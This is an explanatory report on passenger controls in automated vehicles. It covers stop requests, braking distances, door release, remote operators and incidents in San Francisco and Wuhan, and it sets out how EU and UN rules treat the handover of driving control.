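The distance a car covers after a stop request has two parts. During the delay before braking, it continues at its original speed. Then it brakes, and the distance it needs grows with the square of the speed:

stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

Speed is in metres per second, so 50 km/h is 13.9 m/s. The table uses a deceleration of 4 m/s², the European target for a minimal risk manoeuvre. This is firm braking, but a car can brake much harder on a dry road.

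| Speed | Braking alone | After a delay of 1 second | After a delay of 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 9 m in 2.1 s | 17 m in 3.1 s | 50 m in 7.1 s |
| 50 km/h | 24 m in 3.5 s | 38 m in 4.5 s | 94 m in 8.5 s |
| 100 km/h | 96 m in 6.9 s | 124 m in 7.9 s | 235 m in 11.9 s |

A delay of half the braking time, or about 1.7 seconds at 50 km/h and 3.5 seconds at 100 km/h, adds as much distance as the braking itself. Any confirmation question that takes longer than that more than doubles the distance the car travels before it stops.

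A designer who wants a faster emergency stop will usually do better to shorten the delay before braking than to make the car brake harder. At 50 km/h, braking at 8 m/s² instead of 4 m/s² cuts the braking distance from 24 metres to 12, but each second of delay adds 14 metres. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium lists stopping too quickly among the risks that an emergency stop may introduce. Hard braking can cause a collision from behind. If the driver behind brakes equally hard but reacts 1.5 seconds later, she needs a gap of at least 21 metres at 50 km/h to avoid hitting the car.

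Standing passengers limit braking further. In vehicles meant to carry standing or unbelted people, the European Commission normally caps the combined horizontal acceleration at 2.4 m/s² and its rate of increase at 5 m/s³. At 2.4 m/s², a shuttle travelling at 50 km/h needs about 40 metres and nearly six seconds to stop, and building up the braking gradually adds another three metres or so. The Commission accepts that emergencies may justify exceeding these limits, but braking harder so that one passenger can escape risks throwing others down the aisle.

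Searching for a safe place can take up most of the time needed to stop. If the nearest safe place on a motorway is two kilometres ahead, a car at 100 km/h takes about 75 seconds to reach it and stop, including seven seconds of braking. Where traffic allows, the car can slow down while it searches. A car that has slowed from 50 to 30 km/h needs only 9 metres to stop instead of 24, and can use a gap that it would otherwise have driven past. Slowing down also lets the passenger feel that the car is responding.

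### At a standstill

A stopped car can still roll or be hit from behind. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium suggests that the car turn on its hazard lights and, if it may be stopped indefinitely, hold itself in place without relying on electrical power. Holding the car this way is particularly relevant in a battery fire. The car could also warn passengers, by text or sound, that other vehicles may be passing close by. Whether the doors open and whether a passenger can get out safely are separate questions.

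Somebody outside the car has to know that it has stopped, or it may sit in a live lane while the company's staff assume it is waiting at a red light. The message to the operator should include that a passenger requested the stop, because a car that has stopped for a faulty sensor needs a technician and a car that has stopped for a fight may need the police. If a manufacturer's safety concept includes a remote intervention operator, the European Commission requires cameras that let the operator assess the situation inside and outside the vehicle. The operator can then check for smoke or violence without relying on the passenger's account.

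Deciding when the car should restart is difficult. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium suggests that the car stay where it is until someone with authority, such as the fleet operator, allows it to continue. The EU requires the ADS or an operator to confirm first that the cause of the stop has gone. This works well for a fault that the ADS can diagnose, but it is unclear what the ADS should check when a passenger requested the stop. All the sensors may be working while another passenger is still threatening the person who made the request. Asking the passengers over the loudspeaker isn't reliable either, because the person making the threats may be the one who answers.

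After an emergency request to stop, a human operator who can see into the cabin ought to give permission to restart. After an ordinary request, the passenger could reasonably tell the car to go on herself, for instance when her nausea has passed. But Koopman describes a case where waiting for anybody's permission is dangerous, in which a person in a stationary car wants it to move because a stranger is trying to break in. If a minute earlier she had asked the car to stop, a strict rule about restarting would leave her exposed to the stranger until an operator responded.

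Investigators may later want to know what the passenger did and when. The European Commission lists the events that an ADS must record, including the start of a minimal risk manoeuvre, the arrival at a minimal risk condition, and requests to and from a remote intervention operator. A passenger's stop request is not on the list. The ADS must also record the reason for an event "as appropriate", so a successful request may appear as the reason for the manoeuvre. But if the car did not respond to the request, there was no manoeuvre to record, and the log may not show the request at all. Timestamps need to be accurate only to within a second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres. To show that its stop button works, a company would have to record each press, with more precise timestamps than the rules require.

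### What European and UN rules require

Point 6.3 of Annex II to the European Commission's regulation on fully automated vehicles requires the ADS to give occupants a way to request a minimal risk manoeuvre that stops the vehicle. This requirement applies whether or not the manufacturer's safety concept includes a remote operator, whereas the requirement to let occupants call an operator applies only if there is one. AVSC offers companies a choice, so a car with a call button and no way to request a stop would satisfy AVSC but not the European regulation.

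A passenger can request the same manoeuvre that the ADS performs when it reaches the edge of its operational design domain. Under point 5.1, the ADS must bring the vehicle to a standstill in the safest possible place, given the surrounding traffic and the road. It must aim to decelerate at no more than 4 m/s², and it must signal its intention to the occupants and to other road users, for example with hazard lights.

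These provisions were evidently written with faults in mind, and they fit passengers' emergencies imperfectly. 

The Commission allows harder braking if the ADS or the vehicle fails severely. A battery fire would presumably qualify, but an assault by another passenger would not. Because 4 m/s² is an aim and not an absolute limit, a manufacturer might defend a harder stop during an assault, though the text does not expressly permit one. The test of the safest possible place has a similar gap, because it mentions traffic and infrastructure but not what is happening in the cabin. One assessor could reasonably argue that the safest possible place for a burning car is wherever it is, while another could insist on the hard shoulder.

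The European Commission's regulation doesn't distinguish between an ordinary stop and an emergency stop, or set a time within which the car must respond. A car that stops in its lane after four seconds and a car that drives for two minutes to reach a lay-by could both comply. Manufacturers therefore have considerable freedom, and passengers who switch services can't assume that the same button will do the same thing. The Commission amended the regulation in March 2026 but changed neither point.

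The requirements of the new UN rules are less certain. Holzer, in *UN Adopts Regulations for Automated Vehicles*, reports that a driverless vehicle with no driver's seat must, as a minimum, let the people inside ask it to stop. This is one sentence in a short trade-press article machine-translated into English, so it is good evidence that UN Regulation No. 185 covers stop requests but not of exactly what it requires. If the condition about the driver's seat is as narrow as it sounds, the UN duty covers fewer vehicles than the European one. A passenger in the back of a converted saloon is no better able to reach the brake than a passenger in a purpose-built shuttle. EU law would require the saloon to accept her stop request, but the UN rules might not, because it still has a driver's seat.

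The UN regulation is also unlikely to include a fixed test for the stop request. When the drafts went to the UN's vehicle forum in March 2026, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that they rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A manufacturer would then have to argue that its stop request is safe enough, and an authority would have to judge the argument. The figure of 4 m/s² appears in the parallel global technical regulation as a deceleration threshold, in an annex table that also concerns the fallback to a mitigated risk condition. GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the drafting paper doesn't explain the threshold's purpose, so it doesn't establish a limit on how hard a car may brake for a passenger.

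The drafts also contain a rule against unreasonable disruption of traffic. In April 2026 the United Kingdom proposed guidance clarifying that the rule permits normal interactions in which other drivers have to adjust their speed. GlobalAutoRegs gives slowing for traffic lights and waiting to turn as examples. It is much less clear whether the rule permits a car to stop in a live lane because its passenger is frightened, and a cautious manufacturer might use the rule to justify having the car keep driving until it finds a lay-by.

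These requirements are not yet binding. The United Nations notified governments of the draft regulation on 30 July 2026. They will be considered to have adopted it at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties to the underlying agreement object.

### What riders meet in practice

MOIA, Volkswagen's ride-sharing company, runs test rides in automated vehicles with safety drivers aboard. Each rider has two buttons above their seat. One has a telephone icon and is for urgent questions and support, and the other is red and labelled SOS/Stop. MOIA tells riders that pressing the red button immediately connects them with the fleet control centre, and that both the centre and the safety driver will help them, but it doesn't tell them whether the vehicle brakes.

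A passenger who presses a red button labelled "Stop" will expect the vehicle to stop. If the button only opens a voice connection, the label is misleading, and the passenger will find this out only when they need to stop. If the button does brake the vehicle, passengers should know in advance so they can hold on. The ambiguity does little harm while a safety driver in front can hear a passenger shout, but it would matter much more in the same vehicle without a safety driver.

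News outlets reported in January 2025 that a Waymo robotaxi had kept circling a car park with a rider inside who could not make it stop. At 15 km/h, a car braking at 4 m/s² stops in a little over two metres, and a car park has plenty of places to stop. The problem must therefore have arisen before the braking, somewhere between the rider's wish to stop and the software acting on it.

The case involved no apparent fire or attack, and it would hardly count as an emergency under the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's definition. A car that goes round in circles may still be driving well from second to second, keeping its distance from pillars and pedestrians, and nothing prompts an ADS to begin a minimal risk manoeuvre by itself if it detects no fault. The passenger may be the first to notice that the trip has gone wrong. An ordinary request to pull over supplies that missing information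 if it reliably reaches the driving software.

### Misuse

One obvious objection to a stop button is that passengers will misuse it. Koopman gives the example of a passenger who stops a vehicle to block traffic. He also asks whether a drunk adult or an eight-year-old riding alone should be able to override the car. An unnecessary stop annoys the drivers behind on a city street, but could cause a fatal crash in the middle lane of a motorway.

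The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium takes the objection seriously and distinguishes misuse from abuse. Misuse is incorrect use by someone who doesn't properly understand the system, while abuse is a deliberate attempt to defeat its safeguards. The two need different remedies. A clear label helps a passenger who would otherwise mistake the emergency button for the one that ends the trip, but it doesn't deter a vandal who already knows what the button does.

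The physical deterrents the consortium suggests are warning labels, careful placement and a control that needs two motions, such as lifting a cover and then pressing. Requiring two motions will prevent most accidental presses by elbows and stop many toddlers from operating the control, but it will also stop some people who have a tremor or the use of only one hand. A designer can add a second input for those passengers, which then also needs protection against accidental use.

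Operators can also penalise misuse, as railways do with their emergency brakes. The consortium expects that driverless cars may need similar penalties. MOIA already warns its riders that misusing the red button may lead to exclusion from the test phase. The warning probably discourages pranks, but it may also discourage a woman who is fairly sure that the man beside her is about to become violent and fears losing her account if she is wrong. A company can reduce this effect by promising not to penalise anyone who presses the button in good faith.

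An ordinary pull-over command is probably better protection than either. The most common innocent reason for pressing the emergency button is wanting to get out early, and a pull-over command lets passengers do that without pretending to be in danger.

The button also adds less to what a malicious passenger can do than the objection tends to imply. The ADS still controls how the vehicle stops and avoids a live lane where it can, so even a malicious request leads to a controlled stop with hazard lights on. Someone determined to halt a driverless car also has other ways to do it. For example, the rules the European Commission added for automated parking in 2026 require the vehicle to go directly to a minimal risk condition when it recognises misuse, so a passenger can make it stop by misbehaving.

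How often passengers would abuse an emergency stop is unknown. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium offered no figures in 2019 and called for research into which deterrents work. Until such figures exist, how quickly the car should stop depends mainly on the road. At urban speeds, a false alarm usually does little harm compared with keeping a person in a burning or otherwise dangerous car, so the case for a prompt stop is strong. On a motorway, the difference in harm is smaller, and the car can reasonably spend some seconds looking for the hard shoulder.

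A company that still fears misuse can instead fit a call button, as AVSC allows, and let an operator decide whether to stop the car. This filters out most pranks, but the car keeps moving while the passenger waits for an answer. If the operator takes 20 seconds to respond, the car travels another 280 metres at 50 km/h, or more than half a kilometre at 100 km/h. The wait is likely to be longest in a natural disaster, when many passengers call at once. Koopman cites customer-service telephone queues as a reason to doubt that remote operators can solve all safety problems.

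## Leaving the vehicle and reaching a human operator

On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in the Chinese city of Wuhan because of what police called a "system malfunction", though nobody was hurt. One passenger's car stopped after turning a corner, and the screen showed a message that staff would arrive within five minutes. When nobody came, the passenger pressed an SOS button, heard that staff were on their way, found that the door would open and got out. Other passengers were afraid to do the same because their cars had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). One passenger reported being stuck among heavy lorries for more than 90 minutes. The passenger called customer service repeatedly,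 but the company only cancelled the order remotely, according to Investor.bg's *Авария на роботаксита в Китай разкрива по-широките рискове от автономните коли*, a Bulgarian news report.

These passengers' cars had already stopped, so a stop request would not have helped them. They needed a door that opened, a safe place to step out and, if either was missing, a person who could help.

### Opening the doors

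A car door has a latch, which holds it shut, and a lock, which prevents the handle from releasing the latch. In many recent cars, the handle is an electric switch that triggers a small motor to release the latch, so even an unlocked door needs power to open. Shuttles with sliding doors need power to move the whole door.

On an ordinary trip the doors stay shut while the car is moving and open at the destination, but it is less clear what should happen when the car stops along the way. In his Safe Autonomy post, Koopman asks whether a passenger who wants to get out at a red light should be able to unlock the door, have to change her destination first, or stay locked in until the trip ends. Passengers in ordinary taxis do get out at red lights, sometimes into the path of a cyclist. A robotaxi could improve on this because its sensors can detect the cyclist. It could keep the door locked for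 two or three seconds, announce the reason, and unlock the door if the passenger pulls the handle again. Keeping it locked until the road is clear would be a mistake, since a busy road may not be clear for a long time.

Point 6.3 of the European Commission's regulation contains two rules about doors in emergencies. Automatically operated doors must unlock automatically "when it [is] safe to do so". Passengers must also have a way to leave a stationary vehicle, either by opening the doors or through an emergency exit. The first rule doesn't specify who judges whether unlocking is safe, and the software may never classify the middle lane of a ring road as safe. The second rule has no such condition, so together they suggest that automatic unlocking may wait for a gap in the traffic but a passenger who wants to escape from smoke doesn't have to. Neither rule defines an emergency, though the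 woman at the red light probably isn't in one.

Automatic unlocking can be dangerous if the threat is outside. In autumn 2024 a woman riding in a Waymo in San Francisco filmed two men who stood in front of the car and asked for her phone number. A robotaxi won't drive at pedestrians, so anyone can hold one in place by standing in front of it. If she had pressed an emergency button that unlocked all the doors, the men could have got in. Designers can avoid this by releasing the inside handles and keeping the outside ones locked. The regulation doesn't require this design, but a manufacturer could justify it by citing the regulation's phrase "when it is safe".

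#### When the power fails

After the fireworks in San Francisco on 4 July 2026, crowds and road closures trapped about a dozen Waymos in traffic, and some ran out of battery. Trock (2026) reported in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that the cars blocked traffic for hours. According to SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026), some people said they had been stuck for hours, but it is unclear whether any passengers got out.

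Passengers can usually still open an electric car's doors when the driving battery is flat, because a second, smaller battery powers the doors, lights and computers. That battery also runs down eventually if nothing recharges it. The simplest remedy is a mechanical release, such as a cable that opens the latch when someone pulls a handle. Car owners can learn where the handle is, but a robotaxi passenger may be in that model for the first time, in the dark, so the release needs to be where people would reach for it, with a label they can find without light.

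The European Commission requires the data an ADS records to remain retrievable when the main power supply fails, but its points on passengers and doors contain no comparable requirement. A vehicle whose doors don't open without power might still be barred from sale in the EU, because it must also meet general approval rules. However, those who assess the ADS are not explicitly told to cut the power and try the doors. The operating manual must tell occupants what to do if something fails, yet it doesn't have to be given to passengers. A separate duty to give occupants adequate safety information may partly make up for this.

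#### Children and disabled passengers

Koopman argues that an eight-year-old shouldn't be able to leave a school vehicle in the middle of a motorway to avoid going to school. He also thinks a 14-year-old might be mature enough to lead a younger sibling out of a cabin filling with smoke. A child lock, which disables the inside handle of a rear door, protects the eight-year-old but could kill the siblings by trapping them inside. An age limit would be hard to enforce because the car can't reliably determine passengers' ages. A better child lock would stay on during an ordinary stop but release if the car detected smoke or a serious fault. A manual release should remain as a backup in case the car fails to detect the smoke.

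Some disabled passengers need more than an open door to leave the vehicle. A wheelchair user may need a ramp, which may require power, and enough space beside the car to use it. A blind passenger needs to know which side the traffic is on. The EU rule accepts either doors or an emergency exit, so a vehicle might comply by providing a window that a passenger who can't climb couldn't use. These passengers may be able to get out only if they can contact another person.

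### What a remote operator can do

In a paper dated 5 October 2026, the United Kingdom proposed sorting remote support into four categories. It submitted the paper to the UN group developing the rules on automated driving, and GlobalAutoRegs has published a summary. The last column of the table applies the categories to a passenger in a stopped car and is not part of the proposal.

| Category | What the remote person does | Who performs the driving task | What a stranded passenger gains |
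|---|---|---|---|
| Remote termination | Disables ADS features until someone lifts the order | The ADS can't drive again until then | Nothing directly; the order may be what stranded her |
| Remote fleet management | Observes the vehicle | The ADS | Someone may notice that the car has stopped |
| Remote assistance | Gives the ADS information | The ADS | A way around an obstacle, if the ADS accepts it |
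| Remote driving | Drives | The remote person | The car can move even if the ADS can't drive it |

The categories describe how a remote person affects the driving. None of them, at least in the summary, covers talking to a passenger or opening a door. The UK suggested agreeing on the categories and definitions first, without new requirements. It also suggested that requirements might follow for how an ADS should behave when expected remote support doesn't arrive.

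EU law has more provisions for the passenger. Point 6.2 requires an audiovisual interface through which passengers can call a remote intervention operator, marked with unambiguous signs such as the international emergency telephone symbol. Point 6.4 requires the interior and exterior cameras described earlier. Point 6.5 requires that the operator be able to open a power-operated service door remotely, which can help a passenger who has fainted or can't reach the handle. All three requirements apply only if the manufacturer's safety concept includes a remote operator. The amendment that took effect in March 2026 left them unchanged.

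The interface must carry sound and pictures, which could let a deaf passenger use sign language, but the regulation doesn't require text or an operator who can sign.

American companies give their remote staff different powers. In early 2026 seven companies answered questions from Edward Markey, a US senator. Tesla said its operators can talk to passengers, lock and unlock the doors, restart systems, change the destination and move the car a short distance. As a last resort they can drive it at up to 10 mph. Zoox's staff can only offer guidance, which the ADS may reject. Waymo's remote assistance agents also give advice and don't drive, but the company has a tool for moving a stopped car from a fast lane onto the hard shoulder at 2 mph. By February 2026 Waymo had used it only in training. If a fault stops the software from driving, advice won't get the car out of the lane, and the passenger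 has to wait for someone to come.

### One call, from button to resolution

Delays in a call for help have different causes, and the one companies discuss most in their replies is probably the least important to a passenger. For example, a woman whose robotaxi has stopped in the middle lane of a ring road presses the call button.

The button needs power and a mobile signal. If it has both, the passenger's voice reaches the operator almost at once. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 milliseconds to those in the Philippines. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, found average delays ranging from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds across the companies that answered. It cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, and notes that nobody has set a limit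 for remote assistance. Even a half-second delay hardly matters when the operator is only talking to someone in a stationary car.

After calling, a passenger waits for a free operator. Waymo told Senator Markey that its agents deliver advice within "a matter of seconds" on average, but that figure covers requests from cars, and no comparable figure seems to exist for calls from passengers. Waymo (2026) reported about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, as of 17 February 2026. That is about one agent for every 43 vehicles, including any that are parked or charging. These agents mainly answer the cars, so the ratio is a poor guide to how long a passenger waits. Waymo treats its official ratio as confidential and declined to disclose it at a San Francisco city hearing, according to the SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

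Once an operator answers, they have to find out what is wrong. The passenger may not know where she is, or may not be able to speak freely if someone in the next seat is threatening her. Cameras help, but they may not show a hot battery under the floor. Operators also make mistakes. Markey's office describes a federal investigation that found a Waymo had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. An operator who misjudges the traffic could tell a passenger to open the wrong door.

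The person who answers may understand the problem but lack permission to solve it. Waymo certifies its agents for particular tasks and leaves the most complex ones to a US-based Event Response Team, which handles collisions and deals with passengers, police and towing. Specialists probably handle these tasks better, but a passenger who reaches someone else first must wait for a transfer and may have to explain everything again. Tesla allows its operators to drive a car only after they have tried every other option. A company can shorten the wait by letting whoever answers open the doors and call the emergency services without asking a supervisor.

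If the car can't move and the passenger can't safely get out, someone has to go to the car. In Wuhan, the screen showed a message that help would arrive within five minutes, but nobody came in that time. Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University, estimates that delays caused by robotaxis in San Francisco take an average of about 20 minutes each to resolve. Her estimate appears in GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation. The estimate covers disruptions to city services, so rescuing a passenger could take more or less time.

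The network therefore accounts for a fraction of a second of the delay, and people account for most of the rest. A wait of a few minutes may be acceptable for a passenger who feels unwell, but not if there is smoke in the cabin, so she also needs a way to get out that doesn't depend on the operator.

### When many vehicles stop at once

Call centres work because people rarely all call at once. Waymo provided about 400,000 rides a week in February 2026, or roughly 2,400 an hour. If, hypothetically, one passenger in a hundred called for help and each call took three minutes, slightly more than one operator would be busy on average. A company might therefore need few staff on a normal day.

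Now suppose that 500 occupied cars stop together and every passenger calls a centre with 20 operators. The longest wait is then:

(callers ÷ operators − 1) × minutes per call = (500 ÷ 20 − 1) × 3 = 72 minutes

With twice the staff, the last caller would still wait more than half an hour. A good average response time on ordinary days is therefore no evidence that passengers will get help when a whole fleet fails.

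Something like this happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to about a third of the city and Waymos sat at junctions with their hazard lights on (Insurance Journal, *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025). Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. But the cars also sent remote staff many requests for confirmation, according to InsideEVs' *Here's Why Waymo's Robotaxis Freaked Out During The San Francisco Outage*. Waymo acknowledged that this created a backlog and delayed some responses (Hoodline, 2025).

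One passenger phoned customer support, waited several minutes, then got out and walked the rest of the way, according to The Drive (2025). He could leave because the door opened and he was able to walk. The city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times and spent nearly three hours on the line, according to GSMinfo's summary. Cars stopped for two minutes or longer almost 1,600 times that day, and people had to clear about 60 of them by hand. One robotaxi held up an ambulance for 40 minutes. The mayor, Daniel Lurie, eventually asked Waymo's chief executive to take the cars off the road, which she did. He later asked for a direct line to the company in such events, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

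Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Better driving software alone wouldn't have solved the problem. Each car that stopped and sent a request for advice was operating cautiously, but hundreds of these requests overwhelmed the staff who had to answer them.

If the blackout had also brought down all wireless communications, the cars could not have received any remote assistance, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Waymo told Markey that a car that loses contact can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over. That would help a passenger on an open street, but less so in gridlock, and not at all if the fault lay in the driving system, as it apparently did in Wuhan.

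According to the SFCTA, Waymo has since adjusted its driving system, given its emergency hotline staff more training and begun to sort problems by priority. Occupied cars should rank near the top, followed closely by empty cars blocking ambulances. Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and makes fewer robotaxis available if necessary. This protects new passengers, but those already in a car still need help.

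American regulators have set no limit on how long a passenger may wait for a human operator. On 31 July 2026 the US road safety agency, NHTSA, asked for comments on new voluntary guidance, which may cover remote assistance and accessible design. Comments stay open until July 2027. Senator Edward J. Markey plans a bill with standards for where operators work, their qualifications, communication delays and reporting (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026), but a limit on communication delays wouldn't shorten the wait for a free operator.

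### Whether an operator gives the passenger control

An operator can do things a passenger cannot, such as check the traffic behind the car, open a door out of reach, or send an ambulance to the right place. For someone who can't get out alone, this help may restore most of the control a driver would have provided. A taxi driver could have helped with a wheelchair or driven away from the two men in San Francisco.

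But the operator can also act without the passenger's agreement. In 2025 Ditto Kasendar fell asleep in a robotaxi in Los Angeles and woke to find firefighters opening the door and asking if he was all right. Sleeping passengers have set off a number of emergency calls, according to The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026). It can be hard to tell remotely whether an unresponsive passenger is asleep or dying, so sending help is defensible, although it interrupts sleeping passengers who are using the car as intended. A short attempt to wake the passenger through the loudspeaker first would prevent some of these calls.

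In Wuhan, the company cancelled a trip while the passenger was still stranded. Unlike the firefighters' visit, the cancellation had no obvious benefit for the passenger. A company that cancels a trip should remain responsible for anyone still inside the vehicle.

A human operator adds to a passenger's control if the passenger can call the operator, explain what she wants, and still leave a stationary car when nobody answers. If the door opens only with the operator's permission, the operator decides whether she can leave, however kind or well trained they are. Requiring permission is reasonable for young children and for passengers who can't judge the danger, but the door still needs a release for fire and for lost communications.

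Cabin cameras reduce passengers' privacy even when nothing goes wrong. Point 6.4 leaves it to data protection law to determine when operators may look inside and how long a company may keep the pictures. Zoox told Markey that its remote staff can see and hear what the ADS does but have no access to passengers' personal information. A face or a conversation can identify someone even without a name. Waymo's agents check whether cars are occupied or dirty, and about half of them work in the Philippines, so people overseas may be looking at passengers in Phoenix.

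Cameras that switch on only when the passenger calls would protect privacy better than constant viewing, but they would miss a passenger who has collapsed. As a compromise, software in the car could check for signs of smoke, violence or illness, and send pictures to an operator only when it detects them or the passenger presses the button. A light or an announcement could then let everyone in the cabin know that somebody is watching. Either might also warn an attacker, so both may need to stay off when a passenger calls for help quietly.

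## Taking over the driving

If a car stops in the wrong place and its driver's seat is empty, a passenger who can drive may wonder why she can't take over. Whether she can depends on deactivation, the procedure that transfers driving from the ADS to a person. Deactivation is the only passenger control that makes her the driver, responsible for what the car does next.

A bad transfer is also more dangerous than an unnecessary stop. A car that stops because a child leaned on a button blocks a lane, but a car has no driver if the ADS hands the steering to someone who is asleep or who thinks the software is still driving.

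### Features that need a person and features that don't

The new UN rules divide ADS features into two classes. According to AUTOCRYPT, an ADSF-1 feature needs a fallback user, who must resume control when the system signals, and an ADSF-2 feature works without one. ADSF-1 corresponds roughly to SAE level 3, and ADSF-2 to levels 4 and 5. In 2022, the British law commissions proposed a role similar to the fallback user, called the "user-in-charge". *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* explains that this person sits in the vehicle and can operate the controls but is not a driver while the self-driving feature is engaged.

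A vehicle with an ADSF-2 feature may still have people in it, and even a driver's seat. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises an April SAE proposal to make this explicit in the UN guidance. When a feature of either class leaves its operational design domain, it must aim to stop the vehicle in a safe location that complies with traffic rules, but an ADSF-2 feature cannot rely on a person to help.

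One car can have both classes. Its owner might have to be ready to take over in motorway traffic, then have no duties while she sits in the same seat and the car parks itself. She may not notice the difference, especially if the dashboard looks much the same in both modes.

### When the system asks

Suppose a woman is answering emails in the driver's seat of a level 3 car travelling at 100 km/h on a motorway. Emergency workers ahead are directing traffic off at the exit because of a crash. FAME's *In-vehicle fallback-ready user* (2025), an entry in a European glossary of automated driving, gives a similar example, in which the automated driving system issues a request to intervene and the fallback user becomes the driver.

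The ADS can wait for her only while it still has room to stop without her. If the car holds its speed in the meantime, the wait can last at most:

time available = (distance to the hazard − braking distance) ÷ speed

Braking from 100 km/h at 4 m/s² takes 96 metres. If the car detects a roadblock 500 metres ahead, the passenger has about 14.5 seconds to respond before the car must brake. If it detects the roadblock at 120 metres, she has less than one second, and the car should start braking at once instead of asking her.

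UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, the level 3 systems for motorways and similar roads. According to the introduction to the regulation on MarkLines, as soon as such a system warns the driver to take over, it must suspend any on-board display that the driver is using for something other than driving. Emails on the car's screen would disappear, but the system can't close emails the driver is reading on a phone.

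Under the same regulation, the warning must grow stronger within four seconds, and the car must normally give her at least ten seconds before it begins to stop automatically. A severe failure can shorten this period. At 100 km/h, the car covers 278 metres in ten seconds. If it then brakes to a standstill, it will have travelled about 374 metres in 17 seconds since the first warning. To give her the full ten seconds, an ADS must therefore detect well in advance that it is approaching the end of its domain.

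The car must also check that she is ready. Regulation No. 157 treats a driver as available only if she is belted into her seat and the car has detected at least two signs of wakefulness, such as blinking or a deliberate movement, in the last 30 seconds. A person can pass this test while absorbed in a film, so being available isn't enough to drive. The UN rules on automated driving systems add that the user must be "suitably engaged", and one sign of this is where she looks. Under guidance proposed in April 2026, the relevant area is the windscreen, the side windows, the three mirrors and the instrument display, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Looking at one of these zones may be enough in some situations, but others may require several. Before changing lanes, for instance, a driver who has looked only through the windscreen won't have seen a car overtaking her.

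Cameras can't detect whether a driver has understood what she looked at. Autonomous Vehicle International, a trade magazine, notes that a car can monitor gaze, head posture and hand position, but no technology can determine whether someone's mind is on driving. It adds that German law lets a level 3 driver turn away to read emails but still expects her to take over if she notices that the system is making errors. Such errors are hard to notice while reading emails.

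If she passes the check, the ADS hands her control of the steering and braking. If she doesn't respond, the car performs its minimal risk manoeuvre. The United Kingdom told the UN working group in September 2026 that it was still unclear when a feature should deactivate after such a stop, according to GlobalAutoRegs. If the feature deactivates while she is still asleep, the stopped car has no driver.

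### When the person asks

A passenger may ask to take over because she enjoys driving, knows a better way around the roadworks, or is frightened by the car. These requests usually have no deadline, so the automated driving system (ADS) can keep driving if she isn't ready. It often can't do that when the ADS initiates the takeover.

People can request control by accident. A sleeper's knee may push the steering wheel, and a passenger who reaches for a dropped phone may touch the brake. A car that treats every touch as a request will sometimes hand control to someone who didn't want to drive, while one that requires a long sequence of actions will frustrate a person who needs to brake immediately. Regulation No. 157 favours the driver, who can override the system at any time. The system relies on her, so locking her out would make little sense.

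Under EU law, by contrast, dual mode vehicles may change modes only at standstill. The European Commission also says in its recitals that systems for monitoring whether a driver is available should not apply to fully automated vehicles. The two rules are fairly consistent, because a person taking over a stationary car has time to put away her laptop, adjust the seat and look around, so there is no need for a camera to detect the exact moment she is ready.

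The standstill rule doesn't prevent drunk driving. A man who has taken a dual-mode car home from a bar because he is too drunk to drive may decide, at a lay-by, to drive the last few kilometres himself, and the rule doesn't stop him. The rule also restricts sober people. If the next suitable stopping place on a motorway is 30 kilometres away, a woman who wants to drive has to wait 18 minutes at 100 km/h or ask the car to stop somewhere less suitable.

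In nominal conditions, the European Commission's 2026 rules for automated valet parking allow the ADS feature to be switched on or off only in parking spaces and designated transition locations. The feature stays active until the deactivation process is complete or the vehicle reaches a minimal risk condition, so either the person or the software should always be in charge. After deactivation, the driver controls steering and speed with no continuous assistance running. This helps because a driver who wrongly believes the car is still keeping its lane may let it drift.

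The same rules include a test in which someone inside the moving car uses its driving controls. Afterwards, the driving must continue "according to the declared strategy of the manufacturer", in the European Commission's words. One manufacturer's car could therefore stop when a passenger grabs the wheel, while another's ignores her. An assessor can check that each car does what its manufacturer declared, but a passenger who has used one make still can't predict how the other will respond.

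| | UN Regulation No. 157 | EU rules on dual mode vehicles | UN Regulation No. 185, with the October 2026 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the system need a person? | Yes, a driver | No | ADSF-1 yes, ADSF-2 no |
| Can control change hands while moving? | Yes | No | Yes, with a gradual transfer |
| Readiness check | Availability, then attention | No availability monitoring | Availability before an ADSF-2 transfer starts, engagement before any transfer ends |
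| If the person doesn't take over | The car stops itself | The car is already stationary | The car stops itself; after a user's own request, it may drive on |

### The October 2026 proposals

The last column contains proposed changes that the UN has not adopted. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council submitted them for a working group session in Sydney on 6 to 9 October 2026. They concern both Regulation No. 185 and its global counterpart. The group's successor has until January 2029 to deliver draft amendments, so manufacturers may design several generations of software before the wording is settled.

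The sponsors worry that the adopted text could be misread as requiring the ADS to begin deactivation whenever a user asks. They want the ADS to respond to every request, but an ADSF-2 feature could start deactivation only if it judged the user available to become the driver. The car would therefore have to acknowledge a request from a passenger behind the wheel, but could refuse it.

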